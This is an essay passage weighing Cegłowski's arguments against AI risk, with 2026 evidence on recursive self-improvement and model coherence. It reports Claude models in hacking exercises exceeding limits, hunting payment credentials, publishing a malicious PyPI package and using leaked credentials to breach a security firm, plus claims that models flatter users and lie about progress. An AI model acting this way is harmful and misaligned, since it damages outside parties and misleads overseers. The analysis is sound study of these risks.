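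Müller and Cannon's version is harder to dismiss, because they argue that a machine better than us at everything would reflect on its goals. Häggström agrees that it could, and asks what standard it would use. A paperclip maximizer considering a switch to, say, protecting ecosystems still has paperclips as its goal, so it will judge the switch by whether it would lead to more paperclips. Usually it would not. Häggström gives one exception, in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it meets unless the maximizer takes up ecosystem protection, and promises 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximizer then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

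Because of cases like this, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) separates two readings of Bostrom. The threatened maximizer refutes the strong reading, that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. It doesn't refute the weak reading, that each such pairing is possible in some environment. The weak reading is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but not to show which pairings to expect.

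The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximizer couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its mind this way would never have been a pure paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer preserves the orthogonality thesis, but real machines might have open-ended goals like that one. Häggström also leaves open the question of moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone wants. If moral truths exist, and understanding them is enough to motivate any mind, a superintelligence might become good by learning them. Bostrom replies that a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp such truths fully. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence would have that faculty, and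 relying on it would be rash.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, from August 2026, argues from biology that separating intelligence from values is highly unrealistic, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is plausible for animals, and it suggests that the way a mind comes about limits the goals it is likely to have. But having values doesn't make a mind kind, and an AI has a different history from an animal's. Bostrom argued that an AI's motives could be less human than an alien's, since an alien would at least have evolved.

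### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

We can't learn from philosophy how single-minded actual AI models are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something close to this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into bias, which comes from repeatedly picking the same wrong answer, and variance, which comes from scattered answers. They call variance as a share of total error "error-incoherence", so a model with 8 units of error from bias and 2 from variance has an incoherence of 0.2.

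On science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety, the models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Model size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally coherent or somewhat less coherent, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

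This gives Cegłowski some support, since a machine whose errors are inconsistent makes a poor paperclip maximizer. But incoherence is measured as variance's share of total error, so a model can become more accurate and still score as more incoherent. If a better model cuts the bias in the example from 8 units to 1 and leaves the variance at 2, its incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.67 while its total error falls by 70 per cent. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several attempts reduced incoherence, which matters when developers run agents in large groups. And a model's answers to set questions with correct answers reveal little about what it would pursue if left to run on its own for a month.

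### My roommate

Cegłowski says the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who spent his days smoking cannabis and playing the online game World of Warcraft. He suggests that an AI might be the same and use its powers of persuasion only to get people to bring it brownies.

This is correct as a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom gives a better example than the roommate. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life, and then digests part of its own brain. Intelligence takes resources to maintain, so an agent that has all it needs may be better off with less of it. Bostrom also accepts that designers could deliberately build a superintelligence that valued contemplation or simple pleasures.

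A modest goal doesn't make an agent idle. Bostrom illustrates this with an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. If checking again carries no penalty, another check is always worth slightly more to the agent than stopping, and so are extra resources that allow better checks. To make it stop, a designer has to give it a reason, such as a penalty for effort or a level of certainty that counts as enough.

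Graves argues more generally that maximization is easier to specify than laziness, so limited ambition has to be designed. This fits an agent whose goal is written as a formula, but it fits today's models less well, because developers train them on text and practice tasks and nobody writes out what they should want. His point about money remains more convincing. Customers pay for systems that solve more problems, faster and more reliably, and there is no comparable market for a system that only plays World of Warcraft. The roommate could go on lying around because nobody could retrain him, but a company would immediately retrain a model that ignored its work.

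Models in 2026 can be persistent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had to find hidden text on a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. They worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to do this and a phone number to register the address, so it tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When this failed, it found a free email service and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter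 a security company's database. Anthropic calls the behaviour reckless, meaning that the model was willing to do harm in narrow pursuit of its task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

The model was far more active than the roommate, but it wasn't seeking power. It looked for money to buy a phone number, and this and each later step were meant to help it get the hidden text. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide the evidence. Some of the models tried to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task, and an internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, although it continued in most reruns from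 earlier points. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would have had little reason to stop.

These findings come from the company that made the models, and the models' motives are hard to determine. In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks largely to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it. Even if the later account is right, it offers limited reassurance, because Bostrom's argument doesn't require an agent to want power for its own sake. The money was an instrumental goal that mattered only until the model found a free email service. An agent with the same habits and an open-ended task, such as increasing a company's profits every year, would have a continuing reason to collect money and access.

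## Arguments from how software is built and how minds learn

Cegłowski's other four arguments start from buggy software, neural networks, brains and children, which anyone could observe in 2016. These arguments are the easiest of the eleven to check, because people have since had ten more years to observe those things.

### Slavic pessimism

"We can't build anything right," Cegłowski says, not even a secure webcam. So he doubts that anyone could write a lasting ethics for a self-improving machine, especially if, as his opponents say, we get only one chance. As an example, he cites a theft that took place a few months before the talk.

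The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a network for contracts written in software. When investors withdrew money, the program paid them before reducing their balance. In June 2016 a thief exploited this order with a program that requested another payment each time it received one, before the fund had updated the balance. The thief took about 3.6 million ether, the network's currency, then worth roughly $50 million.

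The fund's rules locked up the stolen money for about four weeks, and Ethereum's developers used the time to write a new version of the network's software that returned it to the investors. Most of the network switched to the new version on 20 July. A minority thought it wrong to rewrite the record and kept using the old version, now called Ethereum Classic.

Cegłowski is right about the bug, but the recovery matters too. People noticed the theft, had time, and could change the system from outside. His argument depends on there being only "one chance", and the investors in the DAO turned out to have more than one.

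This argument is also an odd reason for reassurance. Firms sell webcams that they can't make secure, and Bostrom fears that engineers could similarly build a very powerful AI without being able to give it decent values. Cegłowski has supplied a reason for that fear. His argument would be reassuring only if the same incompetence also kept anyone from building the powerful AI.

The "thousands of rounds" of self-modification he mentions make the problem worse. If each redesign has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the machine's values, and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance that the values survive a thousand rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. After five thousand rounds it is below 1 per cent.

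Graves replies for MIRI that this is "a good reason not to try". Developers should aim for machines that pursue limited tasks, have little effect on anything else and let people correct them, so that nobody has to solve ethics or get everything right the first time. In the example, people who check the machine after every round can catch a mistake before the next round builds on it. This seems to me the right answer, though it is still only a plan. Graves admits that a company may not choose the safer design if it reduces profits or lets a competitor get ahead.

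Developers in 2026 train values into a model rather than writing them as code, and the results are mixed. In the June 2026 thread on Hacker News, one commenter said AI had proved easier to align than people feared. Another answered that current models flatter their users, lie about their progress and get round access restrictions. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, even the newer models took a severely harmful action in about 30 per cent of runs. Anthropic built that test around a failure that had already happened, so 30 per cent isn't the rate in ordinary use, but it is far too high for anyone who gets only one chance.

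### Actual AI

In 2016 Cegłowski said that AI was succeeding by "pouring absolutely massive amounts of data into relatively simple neural networks", and he thought its breakthroughs depended more on the data than on new algorithms. He added that a trained network is opaque and that there is no way to tweak it repeatedly "short of retraining on even more data".

Graves wrote that the point "may be true", and then, in brackets, that it may not be. His main answer was that people should study the dangers of smarter-than-human AI whether or not it was close.

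Cegłowski was right about scale. Developers later built language models by training large networks on enormous amounts of text, though one Hacker News commenter still takes the need for so much data as a sign that something is wrong with the method. He was also right that these networks are opaque. Anthropic had to revise its explanation of why its own models had attacked real systems, which it probably wouldn't have needed to do if it could identify their motives by inspecting the network. Opacity isn't very reassuring, though, because it also prevents developers from checking a model's values this way.

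Cegłowski was wrong about algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has access to figures that AI companies usually keep secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he says that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on LessWrong, points out that the largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for research. His colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

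The line between algorithms and scale is blurred, however, which partly supports Cegłowski's argument. Some techniques help only in big training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines one that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Crediting the whole fourfold gain to the algorithm overlooks the computing power needed to achieve it.

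The claim that there is nowhere to tweak has aged worst. An AI that can do AI research can work on the whole process that produces the next model. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, with the figure doubling about every 3.6 months.

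### Brain surgery

Cegłowski argues that he can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he is the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived, because brains are too interconnected. He expects AI to be similar. But a hard takeoff, the rise to superintelligence in days or weeks, requires some feature of the AI that can be improved repeatedly to make it better at improving itself.

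This is a reasonable description of a trained network, whose abilities are spread over billions of numbers. Nobody knows which of them to change to make it a better researcher. But an AI doesn't need to operate on itself. It can rewrite the code that trains its successor, speed up the software it runs on, help design faster chips, or run more copies. Graves gives the example of an AI that finds a way to do a neural network's arithmetic with less computation, installs the change and restarts, which a surgeon who discovered a better kind of neuron could not do with their own brain.

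Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, does roughly this. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps. A programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and a program, called the evaluator, that scores attempts. Language models propose changes, the evaluator runs and ranks them, and the best correct programs are kept as starting points for further changes. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) notes that Google's engineers have applied the system to data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the matrix multiplications that take up much of a model's training. Google DeepMind reported that one of the resulting improvements cut the training time of Gemini, the model behind AlphaEvolve, by 1 per cent.

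So an AI has sped up its own training without anyone editing the inside of its network. But a 1 per cent gain is far from runaway self-improvement, and people did a lot of the work. People also did much of the work in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), where Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The system tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers had to set up the problem, do a small run, find out why the results fell short on fresh data, and then do a larger run and fix the computing bottlenecks it caused.

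Graves mentions one more obstacle in a footnote. An AI that builds a "child" has to pass on whatever it thinks important. If it doubts that it can, it has a reason not to build one, and the argument from Slavic pessimism would then apply to the machine as well as to us. This is less reassuring when the AI is doing its job at a company that wants a better model.

### Whether the gains compound

The best evidence on the whole loop comes from METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*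 that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If algorithms alone caused the doubling, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must have increased fourfold to ninefold. Cotra raises the estimate to about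 tenfold to allow for easy discoveries having already been made. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. If each such gain speeds up the next, Cotra says, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Others read the same figures differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the formula

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

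Ten times the labour with no extra computing gives about 3.5 times the progress. But a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to buy them more computing for experiments, which also speeds up progress. When Tadepalli includes this effect, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. This matters for a hard takeoff because an AI that can rewrite its code in days still can't get a new data centre built that quickly.

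The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in reasoning. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, perhaps because the company got the same benefit later. If so, the rate of improvement doubled once at each company, and there is no reason to expect it to double again.

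A late start on reasoning training can't be the full explanation, at least at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) looked at how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from the company's own codebase. From 2022 to early 2026 the measure of error fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI took these measurements before any reasoning training, so a late start on that training wouldn't produce this result. The figures don't identify the cause, though, and bigger training runs could be part of it.

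Economists' models make the disagreement more exact. Davidson describes a number r,

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs,

which indicates how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the hardware stays fixed, and that doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the amount of research the AIs can do. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the next takes a little over four, and the one after that takes three. If r is one half, they take six months, then twelve, then twenty-four. Above 1 there is an explosion, at least until something else gets in the way, and below 1 it fizzles out. Estimates of r from recent years may be too high, because growing training runs made new algorithms look better than they would have on fixed hardware. Davidson thinks the error is probably small, since companies seem to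 measure their progress every few months, but has asked them to publish the data that would settle it.

This calculation assumes that the AI researchers never have to wait for a computer. A Hacker News commenter doubted it, saying that an AI told to build and test a hundred improved versions of itself would use up the available computing power. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far thinking can replace computing in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, thinking was a good substitute for computing, so self-improvement could accelerate rapidly through software alone. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, more of one was no use without more of the other, so self-improvement would soon stall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds shortages of human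 labour and data to the possible bottlenecks.

METR reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, which Mowshowitz (2026) regrets in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. I don't think anyone outside the companies can now say with confidence whether r is above 1 or whether computing will run short first. Cegłowski was right to ask what could be optimized over and over, but wrong to think nothing could. The interconnectedness of networks has also mattered much less than the supply of chips. So far, people have observed a company with a large staff and huge data centres moving perhaps twice as fast as it did the year before, which is slower than a hard takeoff.

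### Childhood

Even the most intelligent person starts life as a helpless baby, and Cegłowski thinks an AI would also need a long childhood. His reasons are that real-world experience unfolds over seconds or longer, the first AI would have only people to learn from, and more intelligent animals take longer to grow up. He concludes that we would have to care for the AI like a young child for decades.

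Graves answers that nine women can't have a baby in one month, but machines may be able to divide up their learning. His example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. He guesses that it had played about as many games as Lee, though it had existed for two years and Lee was 33.

The guess is wrong by a factor of hundreds. If Lee had played ten games every day from the age of five, he would have reached about 100,000. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version of AlphaGo, which first learned from about 160,000 games between people. One of its networks then learned to judge positions from 30 million games the program had played against itself.

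The correct figure supports Graves's point about speed, because it means that a machine can fit several hundred lifetimes of play into a short time. It also shows how much less the machine learned from each game than a human does. That hardly matters in Go, where playing another game uses little electricity and the rules decide who won, but it matters a great deal when each lesson takes a week or needs a willing patient.

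Graves's other example is medicine. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, sees 5,000 a year and 100,000 over 20 years. Graves estimates that Britain's National Health Service deals with 100,000 people in 3.6 hours, which comes to about 243 million visits a year. A program that learned from a year of the service's records would therefore have nearly 50,000 years of one doctor's experience.

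The sum is right, but a record contains only what the doctor thought worth writing down, which leaves out details such as the patient's hesitation before answering. The program also can't ask another question or try a different drug to see what happens. Records can also mislead. Doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, who die more often, so a careless learner might conclude that the treatments kill. And much of the 50,000 years would be repeated cases of common complaints like sore throats.

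Language models have since shown how much a system can learn by reading. They learn first from text that took people centuries to write, and then, as Kaplan describes, a second stage of training teaches them to solve science problems and write code. A program can check a piece of code in seconds, and thousands of copies of a model can practise at once. None of this took decades. Cegłowski's comparison with animals was a poor guide because an animal can't pass on what it has learned to its offspring at birth, whereas a developer can train a model once and copy it as often as the hardware allows.

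The rest of the argument is about skills that depend on slow feedback. An AI can't find out in an afternoon whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years, or how a rival government will respond to a threat, and running more copies won't speed up the answer. A superintelligence could get some of that knowledge from books, but it would have to wait for the rest, as people do, or act without it.
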